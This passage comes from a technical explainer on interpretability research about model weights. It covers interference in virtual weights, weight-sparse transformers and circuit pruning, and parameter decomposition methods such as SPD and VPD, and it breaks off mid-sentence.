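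They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, in six groups. The 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions make 5,120 possible inputs.

| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | 21.0 million |
| Tokens and positions | Features | 21.0 million |
| Features | Logits | 16.8 million |
| Tokens and positions, through four heads | Logits | 83.9 million |
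| Tokens and positions, through four heads | Features | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens and positions | Attention scores in four heads | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, over 100 times the original number of parameters. The expanded model gives exactly the same predictions as the original once a correction makes up for the transcoder's errors.

The virtual weights can't vary independently in the original model because they all share its 2.9 million parameters. Removing one virtual weight is easy in the expanded version, but no edit to the original matrices would remove only that weight. The effects described below therefore apply to the expanded version.

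### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use the toy model's second definition, under which interference weights are either irrelevant or harmful. They measure irrelevance and harm separately.

Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let c be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits on one input. Then

effectiveness = ½ × E[Varₚ(c)]

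where Varₚ is the variance of these amounts across the vocabulary, with each token counted in proportion to its predicted probability. The result approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, for predictions with and without the weight. If a weight raises every logit equally, the variance is zero, as it should be.

For a weight w that leads to a single logit, the formula becomes

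effectiveness = ½ × w² × E[a² × p(1 − p)]

where a is the source's activation and p is the probability of the target token. (For an input token, a is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it isn't.) This resembles the square of the Wanda score used in pruning, but the factor p(1 − p) also accounts for what happens after the signal arrives. Suppose a token has a weight of 1 to a word with a probability of 20% and a weight of 2 to a word with a probability of 0.01%. When the token is present, the effectiveness is about 0.08 for the first weight and 0.0002 for the second. The larger weight is 400 times less effective, because the other paths have already made its target very unlikely.

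Turner and colleagues score a weight that leads to a feature by recomputing the feature's activation without that weight. The score can therefore pick up weights that keep a feature switched off, which ERA and TWERA miss.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone removes the weight. For a weight to a single logit, the exact formula is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − exp(−aw))) + aw × y]

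where y is 1 if the target token really comes next and 0 otherwise. Take the weight of 1 to a word with a probability of 20%. When a different word comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135, so the weight was harmful. When the target word comes next, removing it raises the loss by 0.865, so the weight was helpful. It therefore helps on average if the target follows more than 13.5% of the time.

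Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding whether a weight helps or hurts on average takes a lot of data. Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights from about 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness for every weight would have taken too much compute, so they measured it for samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

### What the largest weights point to

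The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". It predicts "E" because the direct, attention and MLP paths all give that token a fairly high score. Each path gives its highest score to a different token, the direct path to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION".

The largest direct weight from "IN" to the logits points to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight has makes the prediction worse. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths make "utions" very unlikely. Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case endings that fit "IN".

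Most of the direct weights from "IN" are also fairly large but have almost no effect. The median weight is about a third the size of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the highest.

In other cases, the largest weights alone are enough to understand a feature correctly. One such feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its largest negative weights lead to "European" and "fran". The large positive weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

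A feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, falls in between. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. But harmful weights are still mixed with helpful ones near the top, because a weight can substantially change the predictions and still make them worse.

In a fourth case, reading the weights by size gives the wrong mechanism. One feature activates on line breaks within repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which might suggest the feature counts tokens. The weight from the line-break token is weak, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace, such as spaces.

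Positions reach the feature through direct weights and through attention, and the two inputs almost exactly offset each other. When the direct input rises by 1, the attention input falls by about 0.99, so together they act like a roughly constant bias. The most effective weights are the negative ones from whitespace and the weak one from line breaks. Attention detects that the text is code and pushes the feature up on line breaks and other whitespace alike. The negative weights then keep the feature off on the other whitespace, so only line breaks activate it strongly.

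To see whether these cases are typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. All the most effective weights were helpful, and in every group the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. They found no such consistent gap in weight size.

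We would expect this because training puts strong pressure on harmful weights with large effects to change, but little on those that barely affect the predictions. Effectiveness is therefore a good guide to the few most important weights, but a poor guide to the sign of the many moderate ones.

### Removing the interference

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them should leave a much smaller model that people can read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing.

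| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the weights raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, only about a 1% rise in perplexity. Choosing which weights to remove by size gave worse results at every level of removal. But even with 85% removed, there are about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the original model's parameter count, performance was much worse.

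A better score might allow more pruning, so they estimated how many weights are worth keeping. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the positive averages were too close to zero to be certain, but tens of percent remained after excluding them. If the sample is representative, the expanded model has at least tens of millions of helpful weights.

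Counting every slightly helpful weight may be too strict. About 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% account for 99%. That 2.4% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters, which might be manageable if each weight were easy to interpret. However, these figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a quite different effect.

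One small model is enough to show that interference weights occur in a transformer trained on real text. The "utions" example is especially strong evidence because it involves only input tokens and output logits, so it can't be a side effect of a poor transcoder. The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over to other models, because this model's training loss was still falling when training stopped, some of its transcoder features have several meanings, and it has no later layers that could use or cancel a signal. Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness this way would take too much computation for most kinds of weights in a large model, so scores that need less computation, such as TWERA, are still needed there.

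Turner and colleagues suspect that no method of ranking these weights would do much better, and that the problem lies in the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose 500 tokens that end French words each make 500 tokens that begin French words more likely, all by the same amount. Direct connections would need 250,000 weights, all of them helpful, so no pruning method should remove them. Connecting the tokens through a single "French" unit would need only 1,000 weights.

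They don't know which basis would work. Splitting the weight matrices into learned components is one possibility, but they expect virtual weights between those components to have similar interference. Their two measures could help people recognise a better basis. Most weights in such a basis would be ineffective or harmful, and removing them would leave a small helpful set to interpret.

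## Networks trained to have few nonzero weights

Researchers can train a network to have few connections, rather than search a finished network for units with few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

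A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many channels (single dimensions) of the residual stream. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post about this work, describes zero weights as a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. This claim depends on treating the model's neurons and channels as its features. If a neuron has two meanings, one of its remaining weights can still cause interference.

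### Training with a limit on weights

After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and gradually lowers the number over the first half of training. The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. A weight that was set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough.

A weight's size is often a poor guide to the effect of deleting it from a finished network. Here, though, training continues after each deletion, so the network can adapt to the loss or restore the weight.

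The limit also gives the residual stream a preferred set of coordinates. Suppose a neuron reads one channel with a weight of 5 and another with a weight of 0. Rotating the two channels by 45 degrees would give both weights a magnitude of about 3.5, so the same function would need two nonzero weights instead of one. In an ordinary transformer, either version would work equally well.

Gao and colleagues made other changes to keep the circuits simple. Only about a quarter of the activations can be nonzero wherever a layer reads, writes or computes. A separate table adds a value to each logit based on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) relies on sparse activations alone. Its main model has dense weights, but only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active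 at once.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one task, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

They then look for the smallest circuit that performs each task. Its nodes are neurons, single channels of a head's queries, keys or values, and the points where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

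Every node gets a switch. If the switch is off, the node's activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. The model's weights don't change, but an optimiser adjusts all the switches together to minimise

task loss + λ × number of nodes kept

where λ sets the cost of keeping a node. A switch that jumps between on and off gives gradient descent no useful slope, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

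### How a model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings works as follows.

1. At the token that opens the string, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects a quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is positive and roughly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark.
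4. The head copies the second signal to the last token. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the attention score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for nine other tokens. Softmax gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94% of the attention. If the second signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is 0.94 or −0.94.

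The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, so someone who started from these parts without a task in mind would have 32 more edges to consider. Gao and colleagues think this would be manageable. They also found that some, but not all, nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100, which suggests that the model should wrongly end long nested lists with one bracket. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

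The researchers used the bracket circuit to predict an unexpected error, which is strong evidence for the circuit. But they also edited the pruning program's output, removing some redundant parts by hand and rescaling others to compensate. They studied three circuits this closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Smaller circuits at a high cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar training loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Deleting only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance, which is evidence that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

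The comparison counts edges, which favours sparse models. Ten neurons that all read the same ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a few in a sparse one. Counting nodes instead can give a different result, as Zhang (2026) shows in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang pruned 70% or 90% of the weights in a trained image-recognition transformer, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognising single classes had about three or nine times fewer weights than before, but they used slightly more of the nodes, about 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points above the original model's 15%.

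Zhang's result shows that fewer weights don't guarantee simpler computation. It doesn't contradict the 16-fold reduction, because that network had learned its methods before it lost any weights.

If the total number of parameters is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at prediction. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and improves prediction. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered.

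Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as an open problem.

### Readable circuits that work differently from the model

A small circuit can perform a task without using the full model's method. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this with two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. In one task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", and in another it continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". A third task requires a full stop or a question mark.

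The original finding held up on both pronoun tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and Drori counted nodes, so missing edges alone can't explain the difference. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller. The circuits also looked readable, but four results suggest that they misrepresent the model:

- Drori made up a nonsense task in which "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
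- In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In a pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token. It still gives the right answer because the value channels left in the circuit respond almost only to names.
- Some nodes changed meaning. For instance, one was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one.
- For the task with two people, Drori pruned the model on prompts where one was male and the other female. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, but this rule fails when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it can't depend on that rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

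Part of the problem comes from the rescaling step before the logits. Suppose the residual stream is a vector of length 10 with a component of 1 in the direction of the right answer. If pruning shortens the vector to 2 but leaves that component alone, then after rescaling to a standard length, the component is five times as large as it would be without pruning. A few nodes can then produce an effect on the logits that took many nodes in the full model.

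When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another, so rescaling doesn't explain all the failures.

These results may not apply fully to Gao and colleagues' circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that using averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun circuit would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori presents the results as evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training.

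Gao and colleagues noted that replacing nodes with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their test of necessity doesn't resolve this problem, since deleting a node can hurt performance even if the node does something different in the full model. The bracket prediction is better evidence, because they checked it on the full model.

One commenter on Drori's post called the evidence about changed nodes and attention patterns "very crisp", but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having usually found the opposite. Another reply suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because a convenient set of nodes is missing should fail this test.

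### Describing one weight at a time

Pruning starts with a task, whereas Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start with a single weight and examine when it matters across text like the model's training data. They sampled nonzero MLP weights from one of Gao and colleagues' models, from a sparse and a dense model trained by Drori, and from Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. Their program analyzes each weight in four steps.

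1. It runs the model with and without the weight and compares the predictions at every token.
2. It collects the places that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens of context on each side.
3. It gives these to a language model, which writes 100 short Python functions. Each function is a guess at what the places have in common, such as "the current token is import or from".
4. It scores every function and keeps the best one as the weight's description.

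Let L₀ be the full model's loss and L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. To test a description, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the description is true, which gives a loss of L_true. It then removes the weight everywhere except where the description is false, which gives L_false. The two scores are

recovery = 1 − (L_true − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_false − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

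Suppose the full model has a loss of 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the description is true gives 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. The final score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here.

A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and is true of no more than half the tokens. Without the second condition, a description that is always true would get a perfect score. A description that is true of a random half of the tokens would score only about 0.5.

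A description might still pass by fitting chance features of the text it came from. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divided the text into 12 parts, used one to write and choose the descriptions, and tested them on another. They scored each description on the remaining ten parts and counted a weight as robust only if its average score reliably passed.

| Model | Pass on original text | Pass on new text | Robust |
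|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The robust rate in Drori's sparse model is about six times the rate in the dense model with the same architecture. The four models ranked in the same order when the researchers changed the passing score or used a different language model. Single weights in dense models are harder to describe because they rarely have large effects, but the sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size.

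According to the paper's abstract, 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a short description that identifies their use. This range matches none of the columns. It may refer to weights with large effects, since about a quarter of those are robust in the sparse models. Or it may come from different settings, because the choice of language model alone changes the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't explain the difference. For a nonzero weight chosen at random, the robust rates are the safest figures to use.

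They also conclude that most parameters in sparse models have an explanation, but that includes the weights that are zero. If 99% of a model's weights are zero and 15% of the nonzero weights pass, then 99.15% of all its weights have an explanation. For nearly all of them, the explanation is that the weight is zero and so does nothing.

The descriptions can still add detail that a neuron's activations don't show. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The descriptions of these weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other categories.

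Descriptions of some weights may fail only because they are too simple. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. When descriptions could mention only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also mention the eight tokens before it, the best one scored 0.83. Even a successful description shows only where a weight matters, not what it computes there.

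### Bridges to an existing dense model

Most people use dense models, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

Training penalises errors in both conversions, in addition to the usual next-token loss. It also runs mixed models, which start in one network and finish in the other, and penalises any difference from the dense model's predictions. Each four-layer model has eight sublayers, four attention and four MLP. Each sublayer could come from either network, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures, so training uses only those that switch once.

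In one experiment, a channel in the sparse model encoded whether a quotation mark was single or double. The researchers took a string that opened with a double mark and calculated how this channel would change if the mark were single. They used the bridge to convert that change into a change in the dense model's activations, which they then applied. The dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply.

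A second experiment used a channel that helps distinguish "while True", which needs a colon, from "return True", which needs a new line. Changing the channel made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

These experiments show that the dense model has directions in its activations that influence the answer much as the sparse channels do. They don't show that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark with two neurons and one head. Training also rewards correct predictions by the dense model from converted activations, so some success is expected. Changing a single channel was enough to influence the answer, which is more informative, although the researchers chose both channels by hand.

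Some other evidence suggests that the two kinds of model work alike. The same tokens tend to be easy or hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starts, and both make the same mistake on long nested lists. But models can have the same strengths and errors without having all the same connections. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model by approximating each of the dense model's matrices as the product of two sparse ones.

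### Choosing among the routes that remain

Sparse training leaves far fewer routes through each neuron. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, every MLP neuron has 2,048 input weights and 2,048 output weights, which makes about 4.2 million routes from an input channel to an output channel. A neuron with only nine nonzero weights on each side would have 81 routes, few enough for a person to read them all.

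A weight that is nonzero after training may still have almost no effect. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron in Drori's sparse model that responds to speech verbs such as "whispered". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, 66 had effects too small to measure on the text they used. To find out which routes matter, researchers still have to remove them and measure what changes, then check that the explanation holds in the full model as well as in a pruned copy.

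## Splitting weight matrices into components

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weight matrices into pieces that add up to the originals, whereas sparse training changes how the network learns. Researchers then interpret these pieces rather than single weights or neurons. Each piece affects the output on some inputs, and researchers can remove it on the rest.

Suppose a layer with two inputs computes

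y1 = 3x1 + x2

y2 = x1 + 3x2

We can split its matrix into two pieces whose outputs add up to the same result:

Piece A: y1 = 2x1 + 2x2, y2 = 2x1 + 2x2

Piece B: y1 = x1 − x2, y2 = −x1 + x2

If the two inputs are always either equal or opposite, only one piece contributes to the output at a time. On inputs of 5 and 5, A gives 20 and 20 while B gives 0 and 0. Removing B changes all four weights in the matrix but not this output, whereas deleting any single weight would change it. On inputs of 5 and −5, A gives zeros and B produces the whole output.

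Any matrix has endlessly many such splits, so researchers look for one that meets three aims:

- The pieces add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs as few pieces as possible on any one input.
- Each piece is simple, which means that it spans few matrices and few independent directions.

Papers on the subject use "faithfulness" to mean that the components add up to the original weights. This requirement is much weaker than matching the computation the model performs, because every split of a matrix meets it.

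### Learning which pieces matter

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, find the pieces by training. Their method, SPD, repeats four steps.

1. It approximates each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ. A rank-one piece reads one direction, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.
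2. For every piece, a very small network predicts a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1 on the current input. It sees only how strongly the piece responds to that input. If g is 0, removing any amount of the piece should leave the output unchanged. If g is 1, the whole piece has to stay.
3. It multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and runs the network with the altered matrices. A piece with a g of 0.95 therefore loses at most 5% of its size, while one with a g of 0 can lose anything from nothing to all of it.
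4. It compares the output with the original network's output, then adjusts the pieces and the importance predictors to lower the total loss.

The total loss is

L = L_sum + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃Σ|g|ᵖ

L_sum measures how far the sum of the pieces is from the original weights. L_random measures how much the random removals change the output, and L_layer measures the same change when only one layer's weights are altered at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalises high importance. Without it, the predictors could give every piece an importance of 1 and nothing would ever change. The β values set the balance between the terms.

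Removing random amounts helps the program detect routes that cancel each other. In the earlier network where h3 and h4 cancel, deleting both units changes nothing, so a program that only removed everything at once could rate both as unimportant. Random removal usually removes more of one than of the other, which changes the output, so both get a high importance.

### Results on networks with known mechanisms

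Bushnaq and colleagues first tested SPD on the kind of toy model described earlier, with five features in two dimensions. Each column of its weight matrix belongs to one feature and matters only when that feature is present, so the right answer is five pieces with one column each. Singular value decomposition could give at most two pieces. SPD had room for 20 pieces and used five. Each of the five pointed in the same direction as one column (an average cosine similarity of 1.000) and had almost the same length (a ratio of 0.993). SPD did about as well with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

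In another version, the researchers inserted an extra matrix that passes its two inputs on unchanged. SPD used only two pieces for it, although more were available. By contrast, transcoders and similar tools often split one broad feature into ever narrower ones as they are given more units.

A harder test used a network with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU units, trained to return x + ReLU(x) for each input. SPD split the matrix into the units into 100 pieces, one for each input. It split the matrix out of the units into 50 pieces that were all active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues count as one large component. They also found mechanisms spread over two and three layers, but these results varied with the random starting weights.

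Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), an earlier method from much the same group, stored every component as a full-size copy of the network's parameters. SPD's rank-one components take far less memory. APD also estimated importance from gradients and fixed the number of active components in advance. SPD instead learns importance from ablations, which makes it less sensitive to its settings and avoids APD's tendency to learn components that are too small.

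The two methods give different results for the outgoing matrix in the 50-unit network. APD split it into about 100 components, one for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues think a badly chosen setting caused APD's result, and SPD does reproduce the network more cleanly. But they had considered both results possible beforehand, so this wasn't a test against a known mechanism. SPD also splits the matrix into about 100 pieces if β₃ is too high, and it then matches the original output less closely.

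### Two facts in GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. SPD's predictors process one token at a time, so they could give both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance, even though the second probably matters more to what follows. Christensen and Smith therefore let the predictors use information from other tokens.

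One test of the method used a transformer with two attention layers of one head each, trained to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat whatever came after it, which requires an induction head. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one component each. The second layer's value matrix used 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to identify one of 128 possible tokens. The components were at the expected positions and reproduced the output almost exactly. However, the first layer's attention patterns differed noticeably from the original model's, with a KL divergence of 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Some of the difference may come from positions that don't affect the answer.

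The decomposition of GPT-2 small used only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and had 96 active components. In the first MLP layer, two components were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original model made that athlete's correct sport much less likely and had little effect on the other athlete's. With the "Woods" direction removed, the model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

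The edits show that these directions affect the answers, but not that GPT-2 stores the facts there, since earlier work has found that editing one place in a model can change a fact stored elsewhere. The decomposition is also based on only two sentences, which leave most of the model's weights unused, so training can write a new, smaller computation into those weights. Christensen and Smith countered this by replacing only a random selection of layers at each step, which makes it harder for the new pieces to rely on one another.

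### Searching for the most damaging ablation

Random removal can miss combinations of pieces that have a large effect. Suppose a decomposition has 100 pieces labeled unimportant, of which 50 each raise a logit by 1 and the other 50 each lower it by 1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged. Removing a random amount of each typically moves the logit by only about 3, because most of the changes cancel, but removing just the 50 that raise it lowers it by 50.

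In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Braun, Clive-Griffin and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire add a search for such combinations. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), still uses random removals but also adjusts the amounts removed, step by step, to make the output as wrong as possible. This search can alter only what the importance values mark as removable. Training then changes the pieces and the importance values so that even these removals do little harm.

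A strict test of this kind rules out a trivial solution in which every text in the training data gets its own invented piece, marked as important only on that text. Each piece would reproduce the right output on its own text while revealing nothing about the model. This solution fails because the test lets all the other pieces switch on at any strength, which would change the output. The same requirement should let researchers combine explanations of single texts, because adding the pieces needed for one text shouldn't change the output on another.

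VPD makes two other changes. It collects any difference between the pieces and the original matrix in a leftover piece, which it always treats as unimportant. It also penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, because a rank-one piece isn't necessarily simple. If two unrelated mechanisms read different directions but write the same one, their sum is still a rank-one matrix.

### How well the pieces reproduce a language model

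Braun and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters and six attention heads per layer on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not its embedding. Of the 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token.

The table shows the loss on new text when the model runs without the leftover pieces. The last column gives the share of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

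| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random amounts of unimportant pieces removed | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise from 2.71 to 2.94 returns the model to the level it had reached after only about an eighth of its training, so the pieces marked as important leave out much of what it learned later. Few papers on other methods report this fraction. The only one Braun and colleagues found for comparison is 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder.

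The decomposition also fails when the search for damaging removals runs longer. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changes the predictions drastically.

Compared with transcoders trained in the usual way, VPD lost less accuracy for the same number of active components. That advantage disappeared when both were trained and tested on the same objectives, though VPD performed better when the test differed from the training. Its components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. Raising the number of available components from half to four times the original number didn't increase the number in use, which suggests that VPD avoids splitting mechanisms into narrower parts.

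### Attention that spans several heads

A rank-one piece of a query or key matrix can extend over all the heads in a layer, whereas most earlier work treats the attention head as the unit. In the second layer of the Goodfire model, one query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%. In several heads, multiplying their weights gives a strong connection at short distances and a weak or negative one further back. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query pieces had very little effect. Most of the layer therefore seems to share a behaviour that researchers usually attribute to one "previous-token head".

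These two pieces are also the largest in their matrices, so here size coincided with importance. But a piece can respond strongly without being important. Another query piece responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it matters mostly after "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". After "she" or "they", it responds just as strongly but usually has no effect, because no matching key piece is active on the earlier word. The weights help to identify the matching key pieces, since the query piece connects strongly to one for "it" and another for words like "there". Even this connection score uses some data, because Braun and colleagues take the usual sign of each piece's activation from real text.

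### A graph with 150 pieces and one with six

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Braun and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the fewest pieces needed for this prediction. Searching with random and adversarial removals left 150 pieces, while just removing whatever seemed unimportant left six. They then tested both sets in three ways.

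| Treatment of the other pieces | "her", 150 pieces | "her", six pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removed as far as their importance allows | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Removed by random amounts | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Removed in the most damaging way found | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces form two readable routes. One uses attention in the last layer to bring to the word "lost" the information that "princess" is female. The other starts from the verb "lost" and makes pronouns more likely. These routes affect the full model too, since removing the last attention piece on the princess route makes "his" the top prediction.

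But the six pieces assign "her" a higher probability than the model they came from, which is a warning sign. They raise the probability of "her" but leave out the pieces that would raise or suppress competing words. When the search can restore some of those missing pieces, the prediction collapses. The larger graph holds up much better, although its drop to 0.443 suggests that it is also incomplete.

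The simple test misleads most clearly on another prompt, "< u , v", where the model should close the bracket. Removing five pieces that write the second layer's attention output cut the original model's probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the same pieces were removed from the graph, the probability was 0.021 under adversarial testing but stayed close to 1 under the simple test.

Braun and colleagues conclude that many published subnetworks are probably unfaithful. Most search methods delete everything outside the subnetwork, or replace it with averages or random values, without looking for a combination of these changes that makes the subnetwork fail.

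The argument is persuasive for claims that a subnetwork is the whole mechanism, but how strict the test should be is less clear. A long enough search may combine tiny effects from many unused parts into a disturbance that no normal input would produce. Braun and colleagues describe a theoretical case where requiring complete robustness would rule out a reasonable decomposition, and they don't have a satisfying rule for when to stop the search. The bracket result avoids much of this problem because it also involves ablating the original model directly. So far, the comparison covers only a few prompts in one small model.

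They also edited the model by changing the direction that one emoticon piece writes, which made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had chosen this task because it looked easy to isolate, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same thing with fewer side effects.

### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Yan and colleagues take a cheaper approach with Sparse Weight Decomposition. They approximate a matrix W as AB, where A and B contain mostly zeros. Column i of A and row i of B form a rank-one piece, as in SPD, but one that reads from and writes to only some of the dimensions. The program minimises

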